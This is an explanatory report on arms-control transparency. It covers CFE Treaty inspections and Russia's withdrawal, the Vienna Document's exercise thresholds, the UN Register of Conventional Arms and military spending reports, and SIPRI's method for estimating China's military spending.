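The naval units did not become objects of verification, but inspectors could request challenge inspections of them. The missile troops kept 1,701 personnel carriers outside the count. According to the US government's commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, neither government had to abandon its interpretation of the treaty. The Soviet statement nevertheless confirmed that in the future all equipment of the listed types would count, whichever service held it, unless the texts expressly exempted it.

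In the other pledge, which was political and not legally binding, the Soviet Union promised to destroy or convert 14,500 of the items it had moved beyond the Urals, about a quarter of the total, by the end of 1995. Foreign inspectors would have no access, so Moscow promised to leave enough visible evidence for other countries to check by satellite. Bush sent the treaty to the Senate on 9 July.

### What the inspectors found

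The treaty took effect on 17 July 1992. In the first year NATO teams carried out 331 inspections of military sites and 264 of equipment undergoing destruction, according to *Nations’ Treaty Compliance and U.S. Cost Control* (1993), a review by GAO, the US Congress's auditor. The former Pact states carried out about 310 inspections of both kinds. GAO put the cost to the United States at more than $134 million over three years.

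Many of the disputes were about how to classify equipment and where a declared site ended. American teams argued with their hosts about how much of a base belonged to a declared site. A Russian inspector in Germany said that American ambulances built on the M-113 personnel carrier should count as personnel carriers, because crews could quickly remove the medical fittings. He also asked why the diagram of one American base stopped at a fence when there were more military buildings on the other side. The Americans answered that those buildings belonged to a separate ammunition depot.

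The only American challenge inspection of the first 120 days found undeclared tanks, according to the Federation of American Scientists history. In August 1992 a team asked to see a tank store at Urechye in Belarus that was missing from the 1990 data. Belarus agreed within two hours and let the inspectors in. Its officers said that it was about to declare the store in its next data exchange, which was days away. Belarus had been independent for less than a year and had not drawn up the incomplete 1990 list itself.

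Inspectors also had trouble confirming that states had destroyed what they claimed. One former Warsaw Pact country reported destroying 60 tanks but could properly show the remains of only 39. Another laid out parts it said came from 43 tanks, in a way that left NATO inspectors unable to tell whether they came from whole tanks or were spares. Some notices of destruction arrived too late for inspectors to attend. By November 1993, American officials still had hundreds of such claims to decide.

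The collapse of the Soviet Union caused a larger discrepancy. Its eight successor states in the treaty area had promised to take over its obligations between them, but in December 1992 their declared cuts fell short of the Soviet commitment by 1,789 tanks and 819 armoured combat vehicles. Armenia and Azerbaijan were at war and wanted credit for equipment lost in battle, which the treaty did not allow. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Reduction Years*, armed groups outside government control held some of the missing equipment, and departing Russian troops had left some behind as scrap. Because the Soviet Union had declared a total, the other parties could at least calculate how much was unaccounted for.

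When the treaty was signed, the two alliances had to eliminate about 47,600 items between them. *Russia Formally Withdraws From CFE Treaty* (Rosa Hernández, 2023) reports that more than 72,000 were destroyed over the life of the treaty. Six weeks before the deadline for its pledge on equipment beyond the Urals, Russia said that it could not afford to finish on time and that the weather had ruined the weapons anyway. In May 1996 the other parties accepted a new deadline of 2000, and Russia agreed to display vehicles with their hatches open and invite foreign experts to look at them.

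### From suspension to withdrawal

In the 1990s, Russia objected mainly to the flank limits, which were set when the Soviet army faced NATO and restricted how much equipment Russia could keep in its own south. Russia exceeded these limits from 1994, during the war in Chechnya, and the parties revised them in 1996. In 1999 they signed an adapted treaty that replaced the ceilings for the two alliances, one of which had dissolved. NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova, as it had pledged to do. Russia said the withdrawals and ratification were separate matters.

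The treaty then came apart in stages over 16 years:

- On 14 July 2007 Russia gave notice that it would suspend its obligations after 150 days, a date that Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)* (2023) records. From that December it no longer observed the ceilings or the treaty's transparency rules, but it remained a party. The United States stopped carrying out some of its obligations towards Russia in 2011.
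- In March 2015 Russia stopped attending the Joint Consultative Group, its last active part in the treaty.
- On 7 November 2023 it ceased to be a party. President Vladimir Putin had begun the withdrawal in May, and the foreign ministry said that the treaty had "finally become history", as TimesLIVE's *Russia formally withdraws from key post-Cold War European armed forces treaty* (2023) reports.
- The same day, NATO members that belonged to the treaty announced that they would suspend it for as long as necessary. The American suspension took effect on 7 December 2023 and covered obligations to every other party, according to Sullivan (2023), in *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on United States Suspension*.

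Between 2007 and 2023, the other 29 members continued to exchange data and receive inspectors. Alexander Graef, a researcher at the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy in Hamburg, wrote in May 2023 that the treaty was still valuable for these exchanges and visits, but no longer for its numerical limits. Belarus, Russia's closest ally, was still taking part then. The Vienna Document, a parallel exchange that is politically but not legally binding, did not depend on the treaty.

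### How far it depended on good relations

The evidence suggests that the data regime worked. The Soviet declaration was closer to the truth than the American estimate, although in 1990 it looked false by tens of thousands of items. The naval transfers came to light because the Soviet Union had to list its equipment unit by unit. GAO's account of the first year of inspections reports many late notices and badly displayed wreckage, but no hidden force.

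A more sceptical reading is that the system worked only while relations were good. Koulik and Kokoski had warned in 1991 that inspections, unlike satellites, need the host's cooperation. In the first four months, the former Pact states used only half of the visits available to them, and a Bulgarian inspector said that with the treaty signed, the inspections were "merely a formality". When relations worsened, Russia ended its declarations with a single notice. The other parties could not compel it to resume, and when it invaded Ukraine in 2022 they had gone more than 14 years without its treaty data.

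The sceptics are right that inspection could not keep Russia in the treaty, but the data exchange did not depend on good relations. It survived the dispute of 1991, the war in Chechnya and 13 years of argument over the flanks. It did require each government to believe that it gained more by staying than by leaving. In 1991 the Soviet Union stood to lose legal limits on NATO's forces, including Germany's, if it insisted on exempting a few thousand vehicles. By 2007 Russia was gaining less, because the treaty still restricted what it could station on its own flanks but did not limit forces in the Baltic states, which had joined NATO but not the treaty.

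## The Vienna Document: a yearly exchange without limits on forces

Russia stopped supplying data under the CFE Treaty in 2007 but continued to exchange data under the Vienna Document for more than a decade. All 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which stretches from the United States and Canada to Central Asia, have accepted this document. It is politically but not legally binding. It also sets no limits on weapons, so a state could double its tank force and still comply if it reported the new tanks.

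The OSCE traces the Vienna Document to a promise states made at Helsinki in 1975 to give notice of large manoeuvres. A conference in Stockholm in 1986 added foreign observers, annual calendars of exercises and inspections. The first Vienna Document, in 1990, added a yearly exchange of data on forces and major weapons, and visits to check the data. States reissued the document in 1992, 1994, 1999 and 2011. It mainly covers land forces, with some provisions on combat aircraft and helicopters, and leaves out navies except when they land troops. Its zone covers all of Europe but stops at the Urals in Russia.

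### A reporting year

Each state sends the others a calendar of its larger exercises for the coming year by 15 November. By 15 December it sends data on how its forces are organised and on each unit's peacetime base, personnel numbers and major weapons. It also reports its plans to deploy new weapons and, separately, its defence plans and budget. If it enlarges a combat unit for more than 21 days during the year, it reports that too. The exchange is not public, although Finland and some other countries publish their own data. *Assessing the OSCE Toolbox* (Glod, 2025) recommends that more states do so, because publication would confirm much that intelligence services already know.

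Exercises have two thresholds. Above the lower one, a state must notify the others, normally at least 42 days ahead under the OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011* (2011). Above the higher one, it must also invite observers. The Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* (2023) gives these figures:

| Taking part in the exercise | Notice | Observers |
|---|---|---|
| Troops | 9,000 | 13,000 |
| Battle tanks | 250 | 300 |
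| Armoured combat vehicles | 500 | 500 |
| Artillery pieces | 250 | 250 |

Reaching any one of these numbers is enough. For parachute drops and landings by sea or helicopter, states must invite observers once 3,500 troops take part. The document also limits each state to one exercise with over 40,000 troops in three years.

States check on each other through two kinds of visit. In an inspection, a small team spends up to 48 hours looking for military activity in an area it has chosen, though the host can close sensitive sites. No state has to accept more than three inspections a year in total. In an evaluation visit, foreign officers go to a unit and compare it with the December data. A state must accept one evaluation visit a year for every 60 units it reports, up to 15.

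These quotas, at one visit for every 60 units, cover less than 2 per cent of units, compared with 15 per cent of declared objects in normal years under the CFE Treaty. If 1 per cent of a large state's units had false entries, 15 random visits would have a 14 per cent chance of reaching one. The visits can therefore catch a state whose data are wrong nearly everywhere, but would probably miss one that has falsified a few entries.

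Under the rules, friendly states can also use up each other's quotas. According to Glod, Russia and Belarus often filled theirs early in the year by inviting each other, which left little room for other states.

### Exercises kept below the thresholds

A threshold gives a state that dislikes observers a reason to stay just under it. An army that calls an exercise of 36,000 troops three exercises of 12,000 has to give notice of each but need not invite observers. If it calls them five exercises of 7,200, it need not give notice either. This is fairly easy to do because the document applies to individual activities under a single operational command, so an army can give each part its own commander and name.

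NATO members long accused Russia of dividing large exercises into smaller ones, classing some as regular and others as "snap" exercises, and keeping each below 13,000 troops (Rosa-Hernández, 2023, *How Russia's retreat from the Vienna Document information exchange undermines European security*).

The best-known case is Zapad ("West") 2017, which Russia and Belarus held that September. They announced 12,700 troops, 300 short of the number that would have obliged them to invite observers. A week before it began, the German defence minister, Ursula von der Leyen, forecast that more than 100,000 would take part. Much of the difference depended on whether other Russian exercises at around the same time counted as part of Zapad. Belarus invited observers from some neighbouring countries, but they could not settle that question by watching the part in Belarus. Outsiders could not check von der Leyen's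 forecast either.

States can also get around the rules by ordering unannounced readiness checks. When commanders give their own troops no warning, the document requires the state to notify others only once the troops start to move, and to invite observers only if the activity lasts more than 72 hours. On 26 February 2014, the day before armed men seized the parliament in Crimea, President Putin ordered a check that his defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, said involved 150,000 troops. This was more than 16 times the threshold for notice, and neighbouring states had no warning.

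Russia argued that snap exercises tested whether its soldiers could react to a surprise, and that telling other countries would undermine the test. That is a good reason not to give 42 days' notice, but a weaker reason to give none at all, because the soldiers already know about a snap exercise by the time notice of it is due.

Diplomats had seen the weakness in the thresholds years earlier. A statement recorded by the OSCE (2011) lists proposals to lower them and to formalise voluntary notices of smaller exercises. In 2012 states agreed only to encourage such notices. Lower thresholds would have made splitting harder but not impossible. With a threshold of 5,000, the army in the example above would need eight exercises instead of five. A rule that counted linked exercises as one would have addressed the problem more directly, though states would have argued about which exercises were linked.

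### Questions put to Russia before the invasion

The document also has a procedure for unusual troop movements. A worried state can ask another to explain what its forces are doing, and the other should reply within 48 hours. If the first state is not satisfied with the answer, it can call a meeting with the second, and either can then ask for a meeting of all 57 states. States used the procedure over the former Yugoslavia and Georgia before Ukraine used it in 2014.

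That year Ukraine also invited foreign military personnel to see what was happening on its territory, starting in Odesa. They could not get into Crimea, and in eastern Ukraine, Russian-backed separatists took a German-led team of eight hostage. The government that had invited the visitors no longer controlled all the places they needed to see.

In spring 2021 Russia massed troops near the Ukrainian border, and Ukraine asked it to explain why. Rosa Hernández (2023) reports in *Russia Reneges on Military Data Sharing Commitment* that Russia declined to answer, saying it had no obligation to, but accepted a Swiss inspection in the Voronezh and Belgorod regions. Glod describes checks near Voronezh by Sweden and Estonia, who doubted that Russia was reducing its forces there as expected. Their personnel found no evidence of supply stores, equipment or vehicles. Such a finding covers one area over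 a day or two, and it could not show what Russia would send there later in the year.

The build-up resumed that autumn, and several states tried the procedure again in December. In January 2022 Russia and Belarus announced a joint exercise called Allied Resolve. Russia said the exercise would stay below the thresholds, while NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, expected 30,000 Russian troops in Belarus. Latvia asked for an inspection to check whether Russia should have reported the exercise. Russia refused, citing Covid-19, and the Latvian defence ministry replied that the pandemic had not kept Russia from holding large manoeuvres. Russia then stopped accepting any inspections or evaluation visits.

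Ukraine made another formal request in February. On 13 February its foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, said that Russia had not replied, and he called for a meeting. At the OSCE on 18 February, six days before Russia invaded, the American ambassador, Michael Carpenter, estimated that Russia had between 169,000 and 190,000 personnel in and near Ukraine, up from about 100,000 on 30 January.

Carpenter's numbers were an American intelligence assessment. The December exchange could not have produced them, because it records units' peacetime bases, not their locations in February. If an analyst had spotted a brigade in a satellite photograph, the exchange might have helped them work out how far it was from home and how many tanks it should have. It could not have done this for many of the troops in Belarus, because they had come from Russia's Eastern Military District, thousands of kilometres beyond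 the Urals and outside the area the exchange covers.

The data had other gaps. According to Rosa-Hernández, the United States complained that Russia reported nothing on its forces in Crimea or in Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two regions of Georgia that Russia occupies. Evaluation visits could not fill these gaps, because foreign officers can evaluate only units that appear in the data.

### Russia's refusal to report

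Russia did not provide its 2023 data, which were due in December 2022. European Pravda's *Russia refuses to disclose information about its armed forces to OSCE* (2023) reports that Konstantin Gavrilov, the head of the Russian arms control delegation in Vienna, formally refused in a letter on 16 January 2023. The letter's reasons include events of 2022, so it cannot have been written a year earlier, before the invasion, when some accounts place the decision.

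Two of those reasons were that the Czech Republic had suspended its commitments towards Russia in July 2022 and that Ukraine had announced in November that it would not take part in the exchange. Gavrilov wrote that any Russian data would "for sure end up in the hands" of those countries. He also accused 29 states of sending some notices late, the Netherlands of dropping Russia from a mailing list, and Bulgaria, France and Poland of not inviting Russians to their bases. Nikolay Kobrinets of the Russian foreign ministry told TASS that Western countries were using verification to gather intelligence that helped Ukraine's armed forces. He said Russia was not renouncing its obligations and that its next steps would depend on how others behaved.

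The fear about military secrets was reasonable for a country at war. But Russia had started the war and closed its bases to inspectors before any of the events in the letter. The United States said in February 2023 that it was still sending all the required information to every participant, including Russia.

Most other states kept reporting, and 50 had supplied their data for the year by February 2023. Rosa Hernández lists Armenia, Mongolia and Poland as having supplied theirs late, along with Ukraine, which did so despite its announcement in November. Russia was the only state that had newly dropped out, as Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan had sent nothing for years.

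### The exchange since then

By December 2025, the German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025) described Russia as having permanently stopped implementing the Vienna Document, although Russia has never formally left it. Armenia and Azerbaijan were applying it only in part.

Douglas (2025) interviewed military advisers and OSCE staff for *The OSCE as a Yardstick for Multilateral Security* and found that a large majority of states still reported reliably. Others, mainly NATO members bordering Russia, took part formally but no longer sent sensitive data to certain states. A few answered selectively or not at all. Inspections and evaluation visits still took place every week, with little public attention.

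Reporting may have become more accurate among the states that still report. Since 2024 the OSCE has displayed the data visually in a digital system, and Douglas's interviewees said that errors now stand out faster, so states take more care over what they submit. But several governments have cut their inspection staff, and the officers replacing experienced inspectors have only known the OSCE in crisis.

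States are supposed to update the document every five years, but all 57 have to agree, and they last did so in 2011. Before 2014 Russia proposed changes several times, but the United States and its allies had little interest because Russia had suspended the CFE Treaty. The positions later reversed, and in 2019 Russia rejected a package of revisions from Germany and 33 co-sponsors because it wanted NATO to first end what it called a policy of containment. Proposals for more visits and more inspectors still circulate, but the working groups that would once have negotiated them no longer meet. In 2026 the OSCE was still making the general case for such exchanges, in an article called *Counting weapons, building peace*.

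### Whether the document gave useful warning

Critics say that measures like these work only between states that have little to fear from each other. *Strengthening the role of the OSCE in times of increased tensions*, published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that arms control and confidence-building measures seem unable to reach their full potential just when Europe most needs them. It proposes giving the OSCE itself a larger role in verification, modelled on the international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates. Shoigu said in August 2022 that without trust, verification "becomes a source of intelligence information". Douglas found that many politicians, unlike their military advisers, regard the OSCE's agreements as "fair-weather instruments".

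Glod and Douglas answer that these measures were not meant to stop a war of aggression. Glod sees their purpose as preventing accidental conflict, in which a government mistakes an exercise for an attack. Both sides then want the truth to come out, so the side holding the exercise has good reason to answer questions and admit inspectors. PIR Center (2022), a Russian research institute, valued the document as one of the few remaining channels for working contact between European militaries.

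Rosa-Hernández makes the stronger claim that the document helped even in 2021 and 2022, because it made it easier for Ukraine and NATO countries to call out the Russian build-up in public. This is partly right, since Ukraine could point to a specific question that Russia had promised to answer and had not. But Russia's refusals were weak evidence of a coming attack, because many states had stopped hosting inspections during the pandemic, and a refusal on health grounds looked much the same whether or not the host was preparing an invasion. To the extent that anything persuaded governments that an attack was likely, it was mostly American intelligence and satellite photographs.

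The claim about accidental conflict is harder to test, since a misunderstanding that inspectors clear up leaves little evidence. But the weekly visits suggest that many governments still find the exchange worthwhile. It is a considerable burden for smaller states, yet those in Douglas's interviews called it strategically important and a fallback for when the OSCE's political bodies cannot agree.

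## The UN arms register and military spending reports

The CFE Treaty and the Vienna Document each cover one region, and their members exchange data with one another. The UN asks all its member states for figures on conventional arms and publishes them in the UN Register of Conventional Arms. The register has no inspectors, and reporting is voluntary.

Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 led to the Register. Iraq had bought large numbers of weapons from several countries in the 1980s, and no official record showed the total. *Transparency in Armaments in South East Asia* (Wezeman, George and Wezeman, 2024) traces the idea of such a record to League of Nations debates in the 1920s. According to *Developing the UN Register* (Chalmers and Greene, 1997), European governments and Japan led the effort to create one after the Gulf War and had to overcome some American suspicion. On 9 December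 1991 the General Assembly approved the Register by 150 votes to none, with two abstentions.

### What a state files

Each February the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), which runs the Register, asks governments to report their arms exports and imports for the previous calendar year. Reports are due by 31 May and cover seven categories of weapon that the UN considers "indispensable to offensive operations".

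| Category | What counts |
|---|---|
| Battle tanks | At least 16.5 tonnes, with a gun of at least 75 millimetres |
| Armoured combat vehicles | Carry at least four infantry soldiers, or have a weapon of at least 12.5 millimetres or a missile launcher |
| Large-calibre artillery | At least 75 millimetres |
| Combat aircraft | Crewed or uncrewed, if built or adapted to use weapons |
| Attack helicopters | Crewed or uncrewed, if built or adapted to use weapons |
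| Warships | At least 500 tonnes, or smaller with missiles or torpedoes that reach 25 kilometres |
| Missiles and launchers | Range of at least 25 kilometres, plus portable anti-aircraft launchers but no other ground-to-air missiles |

The World Peace Foundation's *How big is the International Arms Trade* (2018) criticises the list for omitting sensors, command systems, and transport and tanker aircraft. Tanker aircraft carry no weapons, but they let fighters attack more distant targets by refuelling them in flight.

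For each category, a state enters the number of items and the country that sent or received them. If it imports 10 tanks of one type and 15 of another from the same supplier, it can report them as 25 tanks. A state that traded nothing should file a "nil" report, because otherwise readers cannot tell whether it had no trade or ignored the request. Viet Nam filed nil reports for 16 of the 23 years on which it reported.

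States may also describe the weapons, which can make an entry much more useful. For 2021, Malaysia reported importing six attack helicopters from the United States and 48 missiles from Norway. Its description of the helicopters showed that they were a type with limited capabilities. Malaysia described the missiles only as "surface-to-surface", so Wezeman and colleagues needed other public sources to work out that they were probably Naval Strike Missiles, advanced anti-ship weapons that can also hit targets on land.

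The UN also invites states to provide background information on the weapons they hold and those they buy from their own industries. It has asked separately for data on small arms since the 2000s, and in 2024 most of the states that reported included some.

### Comparing sellers' reports with buyers'

The Register has one built-in check, since the exporter and the importer should both report the same delivery and a reader can compare their entries. Hungary, for instance, reported importing 100 T-72 tanks from Belarus in 1996, but Belarus reported no exports to Hungary for that or any earlier year.

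Belarus probably left out a sale, since Hungary had no obvious reason to invent 100 tanks, but the two entries alone don't show which country was right. Both countries belonged to the CFE Treaty, so other members could look for the tanks in Hungary's yearly declaration and send inspectors to count them, while the Register gave its readers no way to do either.

Chalmers and Greene compared the reports that states filed in 1997. Exporters listed 152 transfers, of which 96 went to countries that had also reported. Only 40 of the 96, or 42 per cent, matched the importer's entry. The match rate for American exports was 18 per cent.

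Wezeman (2019), in *Reporting to the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms for 2017*, found even less agreement two decades later. Of the 306 entries in exporters' reports for 2017, 78 covered items outside the seven categories or for non-military use, or gave mistaken quantities. Another 141 named importers that had filed no report, and six named no recipient. Of the remaining 81 entries, 20 (25 per cent) matched, even though Wezeman allowed for slight differences between figures. The two studies may not have applied the same standard, so the fall from 42 to 25 per cent doesn't prove that reporting got worse, but it had clearly not improved much.

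Many mismatches have innocent causes. The United States does not report weapons that it leases or lends, because it still owns them, but the countries that receive them often report them. Two governments can also record the same delivery in different years or put the same vehicle in different categories. Some governments make mistakes. Japan entered its 2017 imports as exports. Turkmenistan reported exporting 530 tanks and 134 combat aircraft to Russia in 1996, but Russia reported receiving none, and Chalmers and Greene suspected that Turkmenistan had listed the weapons it owned.

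Comparing buyers' and sellers' reports cannot reveal a sale that both governments leave out. A buyer and a seller are usually on good terms, unlike CFE inspectors and their hosts, and may both want to keep a deal quiet. Chalmers and Greene warn against wanting every entry to match, because two governments can agree on what to write before they file. Russia has never reported exports to Algeria or Egypt, although other official Russian sources mention them. For many years Sweden named the buyers of its missiles but marked the quantities as classified.

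### How many states report

Participation peaked in the early 2000s, when about two-thirds of UN members reported. The counts below come from Chalmers and Greene for 1992; Wezeman for 2001 to 2017; Wezeman, Béraud-Sudreau and Wezeman (2020), in *Transparency in Arms Procurement*, for 2018; and UNODA for 2023.

| Year of the transfers | States reporting |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 82 |
| 2001 | 124 |
| 2013 | 62 |
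| 2016 | 45 |
| 2017 | 48 |
| 2018 | 43 |
| 2023 | 69 |

These numbers depend on the date of the count. The United Nations had received only 36 reports for 2017 by July 2018 (United Nations, 2018), and 12 more had arrived by March 2019. UNODA's yearbook for 2024 gives 69 reports in one place and 65 in another.

Exporters are much more likely to report than importers. Nine of the ten largest exporters of 2013–17 reported for 2017, compared with three of the ten largest importers. Because the exporters report, UNODA can estimate that the Register captures about 90 per cent of the world arms trade by volume, even in years when most states file nothing. For 2017, 29 exporters named 86 countries as recipients. Only 33 of those countries filed a report, and 15 of the 33 said they had imported nothing. Some of the 15 may have been right, since exporters also list items outside the Register's seven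 categories.

Reporting to the Register is weakest in the regions where a build-up would be most worrying. For 2017, 36 of 47 European states reported, but only one of 15 in the Middle East and one of 54 in Africa did. Most Arab governments did not take part in the 1990s because the Register did not cover nuclear weapons.

Some causes are more mundane. Officials in South East Asia told Wezeman and colleagues that three months was too short to collect figures from several ministries. They also said staff often moved to other jobs before they could pass on what they knew about reporting.

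Much of the recent recovery in reporting may come from a change to the Arms Trade Treaty's reporting form. The treaty, which took effect in 2014, requires its members to report their arms transfers in almost the same format as the Register. For 2017, 18 UN members sent a report to the treaty's secretariat but not to the Register. The treaty's form has since gained a box that governments can tick to let UNODA reuse the data. *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026), UNODA's yearly request to governments, mentions this option. If those 18 states had ticked such a box for 2017, the Register would have had 66 reports instead of 48, close to the 69 it received in 2024. UNODA credits the arrangement with part of the increase.

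This makes the Register more complete, but it doesn't mean governments have become more open. Treaty members can share their reports only with other members, if they choose, and 19 of the 69 that had reported for 2022 by late 2023 did so.

### Why holdings stayed optional

The governments that set up the Register expected to add holdings and domestic procurement later. Without this information, the Register reveals more about countries that import their weapons than about countries that make their own, because a country should report the tanks it buys abroad but need not report those it builds at home.

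Groups of government experts review the Register every few years and decide by consensus, so one member can block a change. The 1997 group came close to widening several categories, for example by lowering the artillery threshold from 100 to 75 millimetres. Egypt would not agree unless the Register also covered weapons of mass destruction, and South Africa and others wanted light weapons included. Most members rejected a nuclear register, so the narrower changes failed too, though later reviews lowered the artillery threshold. The 1997 group also could not agree to give holdings and domestic procurement the same status as transfers, and the 2019 group could not agree on a change either.

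Part of the difficulty is that figures on holdings would reveal more than figures on exports. At least one foreign government already knows about an export, but a state may be the only one with an accurate count of its own stocks. The Register's only check, comparing matching entries from two states, would not work because no other state would report those stocks. Reliable figures on holdings would need something closer to the CFE Treaty's inspections, which few governments outside Europe have shown interest in.

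In 2024 only 15 states gave figures on holdings and five on purchases from their own industries. Some states give very little detail. For example, the United States reported that it bought eight warships from its own shipyards in 2017, but did not name the types.

Officials in South East Asia, where most states import their major weapons, accepted that the rules were unequal but said this did not affect their decisions to report. The inequality may therefore do less to discourage participation than to limit what the Register can show about the largest military powers, most of which make their own weapons.

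The latest expert group, with 19 members and an Argentine chair, first met in December 2024 and planned two more sessions for February and May 2025. In October 2025, Russia told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that it considered the Register a key means of transparency but was sceptical of attempts to widen it. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 15th plenary meeting* (2025), Russia complained that some had used the Register for purposes outside its scope, including arms embargoes. UNODA still describes figures on holdings and domestic procurement as optional.

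### China's absence over Taiwan

China reported regularly during the Register's first years. In 1997 it identified an imported weapon by type for the first time, listing 22 Su-27 combat aircraft from Russia. But in 1996 and 1997 the United States listed its arms exports to Taiwan, which China regards as part of its territory. China replied that these exports were "neither legitimate nor transfers between sovereign States" and asked the UN to delete such entries from future reports.

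China objected to Taiwan appearing as a recipient alongside sovereign states in a UN document, not to the number of weapons listed, so correcting a figure or recounting the weapons could not have settled the dispute. The United States had a reasonable basis for listing Taiwan, since it was one of the world's 25 largest arms importers and a record of military build-ups would be incomplete without it.

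China soon stopped reporting and did not return until 2007, after the United States had stopped listing Taiwan. The Register now covers only transfers between UN members, which excludes Taiwan. This gave China what it wanted on Taiwan's status but removed a large flow of arms from the official record.

While China was not reporting to the Register, many of its imports still appeared in reports from Russia, its main supplier. Its exports were harder to track because many of its customers did not report. China publishes no national report on its arms exports, so the Register has been an important official source for them.

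China's reporting since 2007 has also had lapses. The World Peace Foundation named China, France and Italy among the states that had not reported for 2015, and China filed its 2017 report after the deadline.

### The report on military spending

The General Assembly created the UN Report on Military Expenditures in 1980, before the Register. States can choose how much detail to give. The standardised form divides spending into personnel; operations and maintenance; procurement and construction; and research and development. It also has separate lines for types of weapon such as aircraft and missiles. The simplified form covers only the main categories. States can also report a single total, or file a nil report if they spend nothing on armed forces.

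Participation has always been low. It peaked at 81 states in 2002 and fell to 30 for 2018. According to Wezeman and colleagues, those 30 accounted for 19 per cent of world military spending. Fifty-seven states, none of them in Africa, reported in 2024. Of these, 23 used the standardised form, 26 used the simplified form, four gave a single figure and four submitted a nil report.

Most governments already publish their military spending. For 2019, Wezeman and colleagues found official documents giving totals for 147 of the 169 countries whose spending they tried to estimate, and 138 of the documents also gave some breakdown. A state that publishes its budget at home reveals little more by reporting it to the UN. Its officials may also see little point in doing so, especially as the UN's online archive was out of service for the first half of 2020.

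China joined this system in 2007, the year it returned to the Register, and used the simplified form. A simplified report shows roughly how much a country spends on equipment compared with personnel, but not whether the equipment money was spent on ships or missiles.

A spending report also lacks the Register's check, because spending such as soldiers' pay involves no foreign government that would also report it. Readers can compare the report only with the state's own budget, which may leave out the same items, or with an independent estimate. States report in their own currencies at current prices, so if a country's military spending and its prices both rise by 10 per cent, the UN figures show an increase although the country can buy no more than before.

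### Whether the reports tell anyone anything new

Sceptics can point out that outsiders already know about most large arms deals. Wezeman and colleagues at SIPRI say that the numbers and types of major weapons that countries trade rarely stay secret for long. SIPRI uses open sources to compile its own list of deliveries, which includes many that governments leave out of the Register. Major powers can also learn about deals from their intelligence services. A voluntary system tends to attract states with little to hide, while those whose purchases worry their neighbours can ignore it.

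Chalmers and Greene nevertheless found more than 50 transactions a year in the Register that were missing from SIPRI's yearbook. The new information was mainly on tanks, artillery and armoured carriers, which are harder for outsiders to follow than ships or aircraft. Their finding dates from 1997, and the number may well be lower now that commercial satellite images and social media have made arms deliveries easier to spot. Wezeman still found new official information in the reports for 2017.

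Some officials in the reporting governments also learned from the register. Chalmers and Greene say that many states, including major developed ones, had no proper system for tracking their own arms transfers until they had to fill in its form.

The reports probably add little to what a major power knows about its main rival, which likely builds most of its own weapons. They are more useful to smaller states, legislators and journalists, who have no satellites. A government can also raise an official entry in talks without relying on a newspaper or revealing its own intelligence. East Asian governments used the Register this way in their regional security forum in the 1990s. The entries' official status also explains why China objected so strongly when the United States included Taiwan in its entries. SIPRI's list also included Taiwan, but it was not published under the UN's name.

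## SIPRI's estimate of Chinese military spending and the official budget

China announces a defence budget each March, but most outside analysts think it spends more than that on its armed forces. In *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, puts the 2025 budget at 1.78 trillion yuan, or about $245 billion. SIPRI (2026) estimates that China spent $336 billion that year, and some American analysts have argued for figures around $700 billion. China's filings to the UN add little to the official budget, so they cannot be used to settle the question. SIPRI's figure is the easiest to examine because SIPRI has published every item in it.

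### The institute and its rules

The Swedish parliament founded SIPRI in 1966, and the Swedish government still provides much of its income through a yearly grant. In 2021, when the institute last overhauled its estimate for China, a Swedish ambassador chaired its governing board. The other members came from Russia, Norway, France, India, Algeria, the United States, Ireland and the United Kingdom, and none came from China. The board takes no responsibility for what the researchers publish.

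A Chinese reader might doubt that SIPRI is neutral, because it receives Swedish funding and Sweden joined NATO in 2024. But SIPRI disagrees with NATO in public. Its *Trends in World Military Expenditure, 2025* complains that NATO publishes no breakdown of its members' spending, and notes that NATO's figure for Canada is $5 billion higher than SIPRI's.

Outside experts help collect the data, and most of them cover their own country. SIPRI requires them to have a master's degree or equivalent and relevant publications, and typically pays them $150 to $500 a year. SIPRI's staff look first for official documents, then for publications that quote those documents, and finally for reports in specialist journals and newspapers.

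SIPRI applies one definition of military spending to every country as far as the data allow. The definition covers the armed forces, defence ministries, military space activities, and paramilitary forces with military training and equipment. It includes soldiers' pensions but leaves out civil defence and most benefits for veterans. SIPRI leaves a blank for countries that release nothing, such as North Korea. Its database shows estimates in blue and other doubtful figures in red, and its yearly fact sheet puts estimates in square brackets. SIPRI brackets China's $336 billion but not the American figure of $954 billion.

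SIPRI also says that it never bases estimates on assumptions. Its figure for China does not fully meet that standard.

### The sum for 2019

*A New Estimate of China's Military Expenditure* (Tian and Su, 2021) reviews the Chinese figure item by item and gives the results of the old and new methods. The table shows both for 2019, in billions of yuan. Small differences come from rounding.

| Item | Old method | New method | Change |
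|---|---|---|---|
| Official defence budget | 1,213 | 1,213 | 0 |
| Research and development outside the budget | 173.9 | 172.6 | −1.3 |
| Demobilisation and pensions outside the budget | 112.1 | 139.9 | +27.8 |
| People's Armed Police | 224.6 | 123.6 | −101.0 |
| Coast guard | none | 11.1 | +11.1 |
| Construction outside the budget | 69.4 | 0.1 | −69.3 |
| Arms imports outside the budget | 10.0 | 0.5 | −9.5 |
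| Total | 1,803 | 1,660 | −142 |

The new total was $240 billion at the market exchange rate, 1.37 times the official budget and close to the usual ratio of about 1.4.

Two of the larger additions come from Chinese government accounts. One is spending on the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force that keeps order at home in peacetime and supports the army in war. China pays for it from the public safety budget, and the finance ministry published central and local government spending on it for 2019. The other, pensions, consists of payments to retired and demobilised soldiers that appear elsewhere in the state budget. The small construction item also has its own line in a finance ministry document.

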